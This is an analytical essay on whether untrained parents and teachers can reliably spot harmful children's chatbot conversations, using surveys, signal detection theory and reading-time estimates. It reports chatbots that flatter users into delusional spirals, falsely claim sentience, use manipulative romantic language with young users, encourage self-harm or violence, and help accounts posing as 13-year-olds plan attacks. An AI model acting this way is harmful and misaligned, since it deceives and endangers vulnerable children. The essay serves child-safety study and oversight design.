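# Can Untrained Parents and Teachers Reliably Catch Harmful AI Conversations in Real Time?

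## What it means for a parent or teacher to oversee an AI chat

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It builds each reply from patterns learned from a very large amount of text and from what the user has already written in the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Others include Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. A conversation can run for two messages or for months, and normally only the user reads it.

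Parents have mostly handled screens by deciding in advance which films and websites to allow. They can't approve a chatbot's responses in the same way. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these responses are open-ended and adapt to whatever the child types. Anyone who wants to know what happened in a chat has to look at it or rely on a system that scans it.

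Many children have such chats. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds. Among children who use AI of any kind, 89% use it for fun and 85% for schoolwork, but 37% have also discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a much lower figure: 12% of American teenagers, or about one in eight, have used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Pew counted all teenagers, not just AI users, asked about support rather than any discussion, and ran its survey about half a year earlier.

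One reason for adults to oversee chats is the risk of serious harm. Driscoll and colleagues cite lawsuits, including one that blames Character.AI for a wrongful death, and a court filing suggesting that ChatGPT validated the harmful thoughts of a teenager who died by suicide. A more everyday reason is that children mostly don't report trouble themselves. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Of those children, only 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, and 53% had not. Parents often don't know that the chats exist. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents weren't sure. Just 18% of parents were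 comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, so teenagers who do this have some reason to keep quiet about it.

### Harm in the reply and harm in the message

A conversation can be harmful because of what the chatbot writes or because of what the child writes.

Harmful replies include dangerous advice, sexual content, manipulation, and flattery that reinforces a delusion. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The testers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help plan an attack. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best catalogue of sexual content and manipulation. It sorts 344 chat logs, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153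 recorded incidents into 84 specific risks. In one log, a chatbot character began using romantic language that the user had not invited. Another character dismissed a user's refusal to be touched, and a third reassured a user that a lie would go unnoticed. The logs came from only 11 volunteers, and the study recruited young adults up to 25 as well as teenagers, so the catalogue shows what kinds of harm exist but is weak evidence of how common each one is.

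Unlike the other harms, flattery looks harmless in a single message. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages in the delusional conversations showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, and in about a fifth of its messages the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The 19 people aren't a sample of children or of ordinary users. But if a chatbot flatters a child in nearly every message, no single message will stand out to a parent or teacher reading the chat.

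In an invented example of a harmful reply, a 13-year-old tells a chatbot that a singer she likes is sending her private messages through song lyrics. The chatbot answers that very few people are perceptive enough to notice, and that her parents probably wouldn't understand.

The other kind of harm is revealed by what the child says, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, disordered eating or a plan to hurt somebody. The danger exists whatever the chatbot answers. In another invented example, a 14-year-old who wants help with a history essay adds that he has been throwing his lunch away for three weeks and nobody has noticed. The chatbot replies kindly and suggests that he talk to an adult he trusts. An adult still needs to know about the lunches, even though nothing is wrong with the reply.

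A single chat can contain both a worrying disclosure from the user and a harmful reply from the chatbot. Yu and colleagues quote a young person who told a chatbot character about cutting, and the character replied with something close to a taunt. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot often acknowledged the feelings of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases.

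A bad reply from the chatbot and a worrying question from the child call for different action. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 simulated exchanges and sorted the parents' worries by source. Thirteen parents complained that the chatbot had missed what lay behind a child's question, and twenty worried about what the question suggested about the child's intentions. These parents saw a bad reply as a fault in the product, but a worrying question as a sign of something in the child that a better reply might not settle. The researchers deliberately picked exchanges that looked benign, such as a request for a harsh joke about a schoolmate, so the counts show where parents look but don't measure how much danger they would catch.

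Parents also lack a settled standard for judging the chatbot's replies. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, notes that little research exists on what makes a reply to a vulnerable young person appropriate.

### Three ways to keep watch

Adults can oversee chats in three basic ways, which differ mainly in how much the adult sees and how soon.

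| Arrangement | What the adult sees | When | What the adult can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | The conversation itself, message by message | While it is happening | Interrupt, end the chat, talk to the child on the spot |
| Transcript review | The full record, or a sample of it | Hours, days or weeks afterwards | Talk it over, change rules or settings, seek help |
| Alert response | A message from an automatic system, often without the conversation | After the system has flagged something | Find the child, judge how serious it is, seek help |

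A parent who sits beside a seven-year-old during a chat is monitoring it live, as is a teacher who follows a class's chats on a dashboard during the lesson. Transcript review happens afterward and is more like reading a diary, though the child may know about it. Some parents would settle for a weekly summary, which saves time but leaves the person or software that writes it to decide what to mention.

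Driscoll and colleagues asked 24 parents which of these they wanted, allowing more than one choice. Twenty asked for alerts, 13 for full transcripts afterwards, 8 for summaries, and one to be present the whole time. Parents of younger children were more likely to want full transcripts. The sample is small, and the parents were reacting to single exchanges; in a pilot, longer conversations had taken parents three to five times as long to check. Still, most parents wanted alerts, and under that arrangement a parent never sees a conversation unless a machine flags it first.

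Some forms of this oversight already exist. ChatGPT alerts parents with linked accounts to possible self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025), and OpenAI has added alerts related to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Meta AI has a similar feature for suicide and self-harm (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk*, 2026). Schools run monitoring software on pupils' accounts and devices.

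### What "untrained", "reliably" and "real time" mean

An untrained overseer is a parent, teacher or other adult who has been asked to watch AI chats but has no training in risk assessment or content moderation. An experienced teacher usually counts as untrained, because classroom experience teaches them about children but not how to grade suicide risk from a few lines of text. A clinician who assesses that risk for a living does not count as untrained. The same is true of the "specially trained people" who, according to OpenAI, review a flagged ChatGPT conversation before the company contacts a parent, who is the untrained overseer in that process.

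Reliable oversight depends on both detection and timing. Detection requires a high hit rate, which is the share of harmful conversations that the overseer flags, and a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that they flag. Either is easy to achieve alone. If a child has 200 chats in a year and two are harmful, a parent who flags every chat catches both but also raises 198 false alarms. A parent who never reads the chats and flags none of them misses both harmful ones, yet is still right about 99% of the chats. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether someone is a useful monitor.

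How many false alarms to tolerate is partly a question of values. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, and thinks this is better than staying silent. Meta says it will err on the side of caution when a teenager's intent is unclear. That seems reasonable for suicide, because missing a real risk can lead to a death, while a false alarm leads to an awkward evening. But after several false alarms, a child may move to an account that the parent can't see. Some parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues imagined cutting back detailed monitoring as their children grew older, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without expecting a parent to read it.

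There is no agreed standard for what share of harmful conversations parents should catch. As a rough comparison, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, sets a 95% threshold for the chatbot itself on the most severe harms. It would be odd to call human oversight reliable if it missed, say, half of the harmful conversations.

The third part is acting early enough to matter, which depends on the danger. A child who writes about ending their life tonight may need an adult within minutes. If a child is skipping lunches, a parent who finds out on Saturday can still do most of what they could have done on Thursday. "Real time" is a stricter standard and means while the conversation is still going on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight in fields such as medicine and air traffic control, uses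 a similar definition, in which the overseer monitors continuously and can halt, change or override a single output before harm occurs. By that standard, transcript review is never real-time oversight, though it may be early enough for a slow-moving problem. An alert may or may not arrive in time. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* said it was unknown how long notifications take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one it should. In the institute's later tests, many of the expected alerts never came.

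### The case for a human overseer, and the main doubt

The best reason to involve a parent or teacher is that they know the child. In Driscoll and colleagues' interviews, one of the simulated questions was whether the child could climb on the roof to see the stars better. The text alone doesn't show whether the child understands the danger. A parent knows the child's age and what the roof is like, and may know whether the child really wants to see the stars. The parents seemed aware of this advantage. How they wanted to monitor chats depended more on their child's age and personality than on the content of any one exchange, and one parent said they would watch a younger son differently because his personality was different.

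Someone also has to be responsible for what happens next, because a chatbot can suggest a helpline but can't take a child to a doctor. Sixteen of the 24 parents wanted the chatbot to hand some matters over to human support, and ten of them specified a parent or the family. When violence, self-harm or intense emotion was involved, the parents thought any safeguard that left them out was insufficient. The EU's AI Act similarly requires human overseers for high-risk systems in other fields.

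Being responsible for oversight doesn't make someone good at it. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight works only if an organisation assigns people to it, trains them, gets them the right information in time and gives them the power to act. Parents already have the responsibility and usually the power, but they rarely have the training and often lack the information. A teacher's position is less clear, because a school can hand out a dashboard without deciding who must look at it or when.

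The main doubt is whether parents and teachers can stay attentive. Gaube and colleagues conclude from decades of research on people and automated machinery that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, which is mostly what overseeing a child's chats would involve. Most of what children do with AI is homework and entertainment. Even in the logs of Moore and colleagues, which came from people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong, the researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 user messages out of 391,562 total messages, or about one in 5,700. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they set their search tool to avoid false positives, which meant missing some cases. Such messages are presumably much rarer in an ordinary child's chats, so a parent could read diligently for months without seeing one. That parent would not know whether they had missed something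 or there had been nothing to find. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

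## How to measure whether a monitor is reliable

Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone in background noise. They still call what the observer is looking for the "signal" and everything else "noise". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its later uses. For a parent or teacher monitoring chats, a harmful conversation is the signal and a harmless one is noise.

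### Four possible outcomes

A monitor who reads a conversation either flags it or lets it pass. If the conversation is harmful, a flag is a hit and a pass is a miss. If it is harmless, a flag is a false alarm and a pass is a correct pass (the standard term is "correct rejection").

Suppose a school's pupils have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot, of which 20 are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. No real teacher could read them all, but imagine that one does and flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones.

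| | Teacher flags it | Teacher lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Harmless | 499 false alarms | 9,481 correct passes | 9,980 |
| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

If 20 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a teacher who catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 515 conversations. Only 16 of those are harmful, so precision is about 3%. Overall accuracy is again misleading, because the teacher scores about 95% while someone who never flags anything scores 99.8%.

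### Discriminability and the criterion

The theory assumes that every conversation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Harmful conversations arouse more on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A joke about dying of boredom may look alarming, while a child who has stopped eating may mention it only briefly. Since no level of suspicion separates the groups cleanly, the reader has to choose a level, called the criterion, at which to flag a conversation.

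If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, two numbers describe the reader. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell harmful from harmless. The second number, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reader leans towards letting conversations pass if c is positive and towards flagging them if it is negative.

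Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but both numbers follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for z.

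For the teacher in the example, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4. A d′ of 2.5 is high. If someone showed this teacher one harmful and one harmless conversation side by side, the theory predicts that the teacher would pick out the harmful one 96% of the time.

Suppose the teacher gets tired of false alarms and decides to flag only what looks really bad. The teacher's ability to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones hasn't changed, so d′ stays at 2.5, but c rises from 0.4 to 1.7. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.16%, or about 16 conversations. The hit rate also falls, to about 32%, so the teacher now catches only 6 of the 20 harmful conversations. Precision rises only to about 29%, which means most flags are still wrong.

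By raising the criterion, the teacher lost about ten hits but avoided about 480 false alarms, or roughly 50 for each hit lost. Fifty unnecessary check-ins seem justified to find one more child with a suicide plan, but not to find one more rude joke.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the two curves. For chats, that means giving the reader better evidence or making them better at interpreting it. Appeals to be careful mostly shift the criterion. In the jury research that Stanislaw and Todorov cite, instructions about what counts as reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. I expect a school letter urging parents to "stay alert" would have much the same effect.

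In the 1940s, radiologists learned that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was disturbing until researchers found that part of the disagreement came from using different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion first, and then to use a high criterion to re-examine the ones they had marked.

The calculation assumes that d′ stays the same when the criterion changes. This is true only if both groups form bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. Researchers can't check for equal spread with yes-or-no answers alone, so they have to ask for graded ratings, such as suspicion on a scale from 1 to 6. Equal spread seems unlikely for chats, because harmful conversations range from open threats to faint hints and probably vary more than harmless ones. The 32% is therefore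 a prediction from the model, and a real teacher who became stricter might do better or worse.

### Why the base rate dominates precision

Precision is the probability that a conversation is harmful, given that the monitor has flagged it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, provides it:

P(harmful, given a flag) = P(flag, given harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(flag)

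The probability of a flag, given harm, is the hit rate, H. The probability of harm is the base rate, b. A flag can come about in two ways: the conversation is harmful and the monitor catches it, which has probability H × b, or it is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway, which has probability F × (1 − b), where F is the false-alarm rate. Putting these in gives

precision = H × b ÷ [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

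For the teacher, before the change of criterion, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.002 = 0.0016. The second term in the denominator is 0.05 × 0.998 = 0.0499, about thirty times as large, which brings the denominator to 0.0515. Dividing 0.0016 by 0.0515 gives the 3%.

This is easier to see in odds. The ratio of hits to false alarms equals (H ÷ F) × (b ÷ (1 − b)). This teacher is 16 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, so a flag is real evidence of harm. But the odds of harm started at 1 to 499, and multiplying them by 16 brings them only to about 1 to 31. Catching every harmful conversation would raise precision to just 3.9%. For half of the flags to be right at an 80% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.16%, which requires a d′ of about 3.8.

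The same teacher, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, gets very different precision at different base rates:

| Base rate | Harmful conversations in 10,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 1.6 | 500 | 0.3% |

Researchers often make half of a test set harmful so that they have enough harmful conversations to measure a hit rate. The d′ from such a test may also apply in ordinary life, but the precision won't, because harmful conversations are rarer there. The hit rate may not apply either, since people tend to shift their criterion when targets become rare.

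*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) provides the best-known published base rates. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither figure is a share of conversations. That share is probably below 0.15%, because a user who has one such conversation in a week will usually have harmless ones as well. The figures cover ChatGPT's users in general, so the rate among children could be higher or lower, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. For other harms, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between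 the groups.

So the invented base rate of 0.2% is about the right order of magnitude, and may be too high if the only concern is suicide. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, someone judging single messages with the teacher's hit rate and false-alarm rate would raise about 125 false alarms for every hit. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives from its own detection system to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. Software that scans pupils' chats for a whole school has the same problem.

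A parent, however, can estimate the rate for their own child instead of using the average. If a child has recently been in hospital for self-harm, perhaps one conversation in 50 contains something an adult should know about. At that rate, a quarter of the same teacher's flags would be right. This calculation supports the argument that parents are useful because they know the child. It also suggests that close reading makes much more sense for a few children during periods of known trouble than for every child all the time.

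One parent's reliability is nearly impossible to measure. With two harmful conversations a year, the parent's hit rate for that year can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if a parent catches 16 out of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Nobody knows how many harmful conversations the parent missed unless someone else checks the ones the parent let pass. Researchers can therefore calculate precision from a log of alerts and their outcomes, but not the hit rate. Reliable figures have to come from tests in which many people judge conversations that researchers have already labelled.

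### Applying the theory to people who oversee AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and guidelines call for human overseers who reliably reduce risk, and Langer and colleagues argue that this depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They divide the overseer's performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person detects errors, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports one given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. For a parent monitoring a chatbot, these might include the number of chats to read, the layout of the dashboard and the parent's knowledge of what self-harm looks like in writing.

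Separating sensitivity from response bias is useful because they need different remedies, even though both can cause a parent to miss harmful conversations. A parent with low sensitivity needs training or better information, while one who sees the warning signs but doesn't want to make a fuss needs permission to act on weaker evidence.

Experiments have found that d′ and the criterion can change separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI, in several formats. Overall accuracy and d′ didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation had a lower criterion than those who worked alone, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the format. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′ but no difference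 in criterion. Judging word puzzles is very different from judging a distressed child's conversation, so I wouldn't assume the effects would be the same size there. But the study does show that the kinds of mistakes people make can change without showing up in a test that reports only accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues build on the idea that monitoring is a signal detection task and place it within a larger process. In their framework for human oversight, overseers collect cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. This can fail if the cues aren't available in time, or if the overseer doesn't notice them or misreads them. A d′ calculated from a reading test covers noticing and interpreting, but not whether the overseer would have had the conversation in time. An overseer who reads the cues correctly still needs the power to act and a workable action to take.

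The rates for these conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a parent can see 60% of a child's harmful conversations, recognises 80% of those, and acts in time on half of the ones recognised. The parent then acts in time on 24% of the harmful conversations, although their hit rate on a reading test would be 80%. Even the 60% may be optimistic, since a child is presumably more likely to move harmful chats to a hidden account than harmless ones.

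Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a monitor who spots every harmful conversation but never acts is not effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy and law to reach a similar view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Signal detection theory measures only part of the knowledge requirement and doesn't measure the other three.

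Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from two other layers. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many uses so that developers can repair the AI system, and compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. Some signals appear only across many users. For example, if a chatbot has become slightly more flattering towards all of its users, the company can see this in its data. A parent who reads one child's chats has almost nothing to compare them with, so even a careful parent would not have a good d′ for this kind of harm.

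An overseer with a good hit rate is worth having only if the outcome would have been worse without them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two alternative tests of success: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the human alone. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that the researchers made steadily worse. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the assisted participants were right only 81% of the time, so they failed the first test. When the AI deteriorated, they outperformed it but did worse than participants working unaided, so they failed the second. For an alert system, the equivalent of the first test is whether children are safer when a parent decides how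 to respond to an alert than when the system refers the case straight to a trained professional.

### Deciding what counts as harm

All of these calculations assume we know which conversations are harmful. Heart sounds can be checked against a reference diagnosis. Langer and colleagues note that the theory is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs, but that applying it to unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Judging harm in a chat usually requires choosing a standard too. A wrong medicine dose is wrong regardless of who reads it, but whether a chatbot's sympathy has become manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation.

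People also shift their own thresholds for what counts as a problem. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to judgments about company decisions, found that the extent of the harm had a large effect on response bias but only a small one on sensitivity. The researchers attribute the shift in bias to what observers considered a fair standard. If people judge chats the same way, two parents with equal sensitivity (d′) could flag very different conversations because they disagree about how bad a given outcome is.

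One solution is to grade harm on a scale and choose a cutoff. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, has a language model score harm from 1 to 5 and counts scores of 2 or more as harmful. On 100 dialogues, these verdicts matched those of human experts in 78% to 87% of cases. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance matches, was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. The base rate, meaning the share of dialogues counted as harmful, also depends on the cutoff. Raising it to 4 would lower the base rate for the same dialogues.

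Experts often disagree with one another, so their ratings don't provide a ready-made standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental health questions using the same instructions and scoring guide. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between 0.09 and 0.30 across the various scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, so averaging more opinions wouldn't remove the differences. OpenAI's clinicians did better but still agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A parent whose judgments matched one of those clinicians perfectly would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time.

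These studies are about the quality of the chatbot's replies. I think experts would probably agree more readily that a child who describes a suicide plan needs an adult. If so, it would help for a test of parents to score the child's disclosures separately from the chatbot's harmful replies, and to begin with the clear cases.

Measuring reliability also requires deciding whose standard applies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether an employer's overseer of hiring software is bound by the provider's idea of fairness if the provider sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. They conclude that without a stable standard, it is hard to tell whether the machine has unduly swayed an overseer. A parent is in the same position when a chatbot company uses its own definition of harm to decide which chats trigger an alert. The parent may care about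 flattery or sexual talk that the definition leaves out, and would then count an unflagged chat as a miss when the company counts it as a correct pass.

Another difficulty is that a conversation can turn harmful gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate chat. The company now has a model write short notes on earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider later, but a parent who opens only the current chat doesn't have those notes.

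A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. Suppose a parent follows a 50-message conversation live and decides after every message whether to step in. If each harmless message has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, and the chances are independent, the parent will wrongly interrupt 92% of harmless conversations. To keep that figure at 5%, the false-alarm rate per message has to be about one in a thousand. Real judgments aren't independent, because a parent who has relaxed about one message will probably relax about the next, so the requirement is somewhat looser in practice. It is still far stricter than for someone who reads the whole conversation afterwards and decides once.

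Hits also need a time limit. If a conversation turns dangerous at message 20 and the parent notices at message 48, someone reviewing the transcript afterward would count a hit, even though the parent was 28 messages late. A fair test of real-time oversight has to set in advance the last message at which stepping in could still have helped, and count any later flag as a miss.

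## Whether the adult can see and read the conversation in time

The last section's example assumed that a parent can see 60% of a child's harmful conversations. The real figure depends first on whether the parent knows that the child uses a chatbot.

### What parents know about and can open

The figures for parents (51%) and teenagers (64%) come from the same Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. The questions differed a little. Pew Research Center (2025) asked teenagers whether they ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". The question to parents, which McClain and colleagues quote, began "As far as you know", and parents could answer that they weren't sure.

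The survey covered teenagers and parents from the same families, so if 64 of every 100 teenagers use chatbots and only 51 parents say their child does, at least 13 of the 64 have a parent who doesn't know. That is about a fifth of teenage users, subject to sampling error. The true share is higher if some parents who said yes have children who don't use chatbots.

A parent may also know that a teenager uses a chatbot without knowing what the teenager writes to it. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of parents never talk with their teenager about using chatbots, while 54% do. Similarly, 44% of children surveyed by Common Sense Media said no parent had talked with them about using AI safely.

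The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and advised him on details of his plan. *ChatGPT Will Soon Have Parental Controls* (Prothero, 2025) reports that they learned only after his death that he had used ChatGPT. Being better at judging chats would not have helped them, because they didn't know he was having any.

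Some uses of AI companions are easier for parents to notice than others. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions from teenagers' Reddit forums with 139 from parents' forums. Emotional support and advice came up in 31% of the teenagers' posts and 19% of the parents' posts, while romantic and sexual use came up in 25% and 36%. The researchers' explanation is that parents can notice hours of late-night use without seeing the chat, and sexual messages stand out when parents read the log, but venting about a fight with a friend leaves no outward trace and reads like any other conversation. That is plausible, though parents probably post about what alarms them, so the difference in posts may exaggerate the difference in what they notice.

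A parent who knows about the chats often can't open them. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that linking accounts gives a parent no access to conversations, history or real-time activity. In limited situations the parent gets an alert that briefly describes the type of concern, but OpenAI won't provide the transcript even if the parent then asks for it. To read a ChatGPT conversation, a parent has to look at the teenager's screen.

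Other companies offered less when Prothero described their controls in September 2025. Parents could switch off Google's Gemini but had few ways to monitor chats or receive alerts. Microsoft let them block Copilot or limit screen time. Meta AI had no parental controls for monitoring or blocking, although Meta has since introduced the suicide and self-harm alerts mentioned earlier. But some classroom products show teachers their pupils' chats on a dashboard.

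Parents can also buy monitoring software such as Aura, which shows them patterns of activity on a child's device and sends them notifications. Researchers have used data from Aura's optional keyboard, which records what the child types but not what the chatbot answers. That record could contain a child's disclosure, but it would miss a harmful reply to an innocent question.

Prothero cites a National PTA survey of 1,415 parents of schoolchildren in which fewer than three in ten reported using parental controls and monitoring software. ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have both agreed to link their accounts.

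### How much there is to read

Suppose a teacher has access to everything and 30 pupils are chatting at once. Assume that each pupil sends one short message a minute and gets a reply of about 140 words, so that each chat grows by 150 words a minute. The class then produces

30 pupils × 150 words = 4,500 words a minute.

Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the teacher can read about 5% of the text. Reading all of it live would take 19 teachers doing nothing else, and reading the transcripts of one 40-minute lesson afterwards would take one teacher more than twelve and a half hours.

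The figure of 150 words is an assumption, and pupils who stop to think or write by hand would produce fewer. But even at 30 words per pupil per minute, the class would produce almost four times what the teacher can read. The teacher could read everything only if the rate fell below about 8 words per pupil per minute, and only without ever looking up.

The teacher could read only the pupils' messages. At 9 words per message, that comes to 270 words a minute, which is close to feasible for someone with no lesson to teach. But the teacher would not see any harmful replies from the AI.

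The teacher could also rotate through the chats. At ten seconds per chat, getting round the class takes five minutes. The teacher reads about 40 words in each look, but the chat has grown by 750 since the last one, so the teacher would miss a pupil's disclosure unless it fell within those 40 words. Rotating works reasonably well for noticing that a pupil is off task, because that usually lasts several minutes, but a single worrying sentence soon scrolls out of sight.

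How much a parent of one teenager has to read depends almost entirely on the teenager. The best published figures come from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), which analysed what 3,363 young Aura users typed into chatbot apps over nine months. On a day when a child used an app, the median number of messages was 6, but the mean was 44.5 and the maximum was 2,865. Messages averaged about 9 words. The table assumes, as before, that each message and its reply total 150 words, and that the teenager uses one app every day. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) suggests that about three in ten teenagers use chatbots daily.

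| Messages a day | Words a week | Parent's reading time a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (median) | 6,300 | 26 minutes |
| 44.5 (mean) | about 46,700 | 3 hours 16 minutes |

A parent could read everything a light user writes and receives, and many children use chatbots even less. Half of those in the keystroke study used chatbot apps on no more than about four days in the nine months. A parent of an average daily user would need more than three hours a week to do the same. The heaviest day on record would take about 30 hours to read, or about 12 if the replies were only 50 words long. These times are minimums, because judging a long conversation takes longer than reading it.

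The longest chats are often the ones a parent would most want to read. Maheux and colleagues found that children typed the most words on days that involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Requests for help with a task, which made up most of the use, were shorter. A parent who reads only a few short chats to save time would therefore mostly see requests for help with tasks such as homework.

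Live monitoring requires the parent to be present whenever the child is chatting. Estimates of how long that would take vary widely. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that young people who had used AI the day before spent about an hour with it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured use on devices instead and found a mean of 2.4 minutes a day among users, a median of 11 seconds and a maximum of nearly three hours. These figures are too low for this purpose because they mostly count active typing, leave out web browsers and spoken chats, and date from 2024 and 2025. The one-hour estimate is probably closer to the time a parent would have to be present, though children may misremember how long they spent. For a daily user, that would be seven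 hours a week, at times the child chooses.

### From harmful message to adult action

An alert spares the parent the reading but adds several steps. The total delay is the sum of the time taken by each:

delay = detection + review + delivery + notice + response

After automatic detection and the human review described earlier, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The parent still has to notice the message and get to the child.

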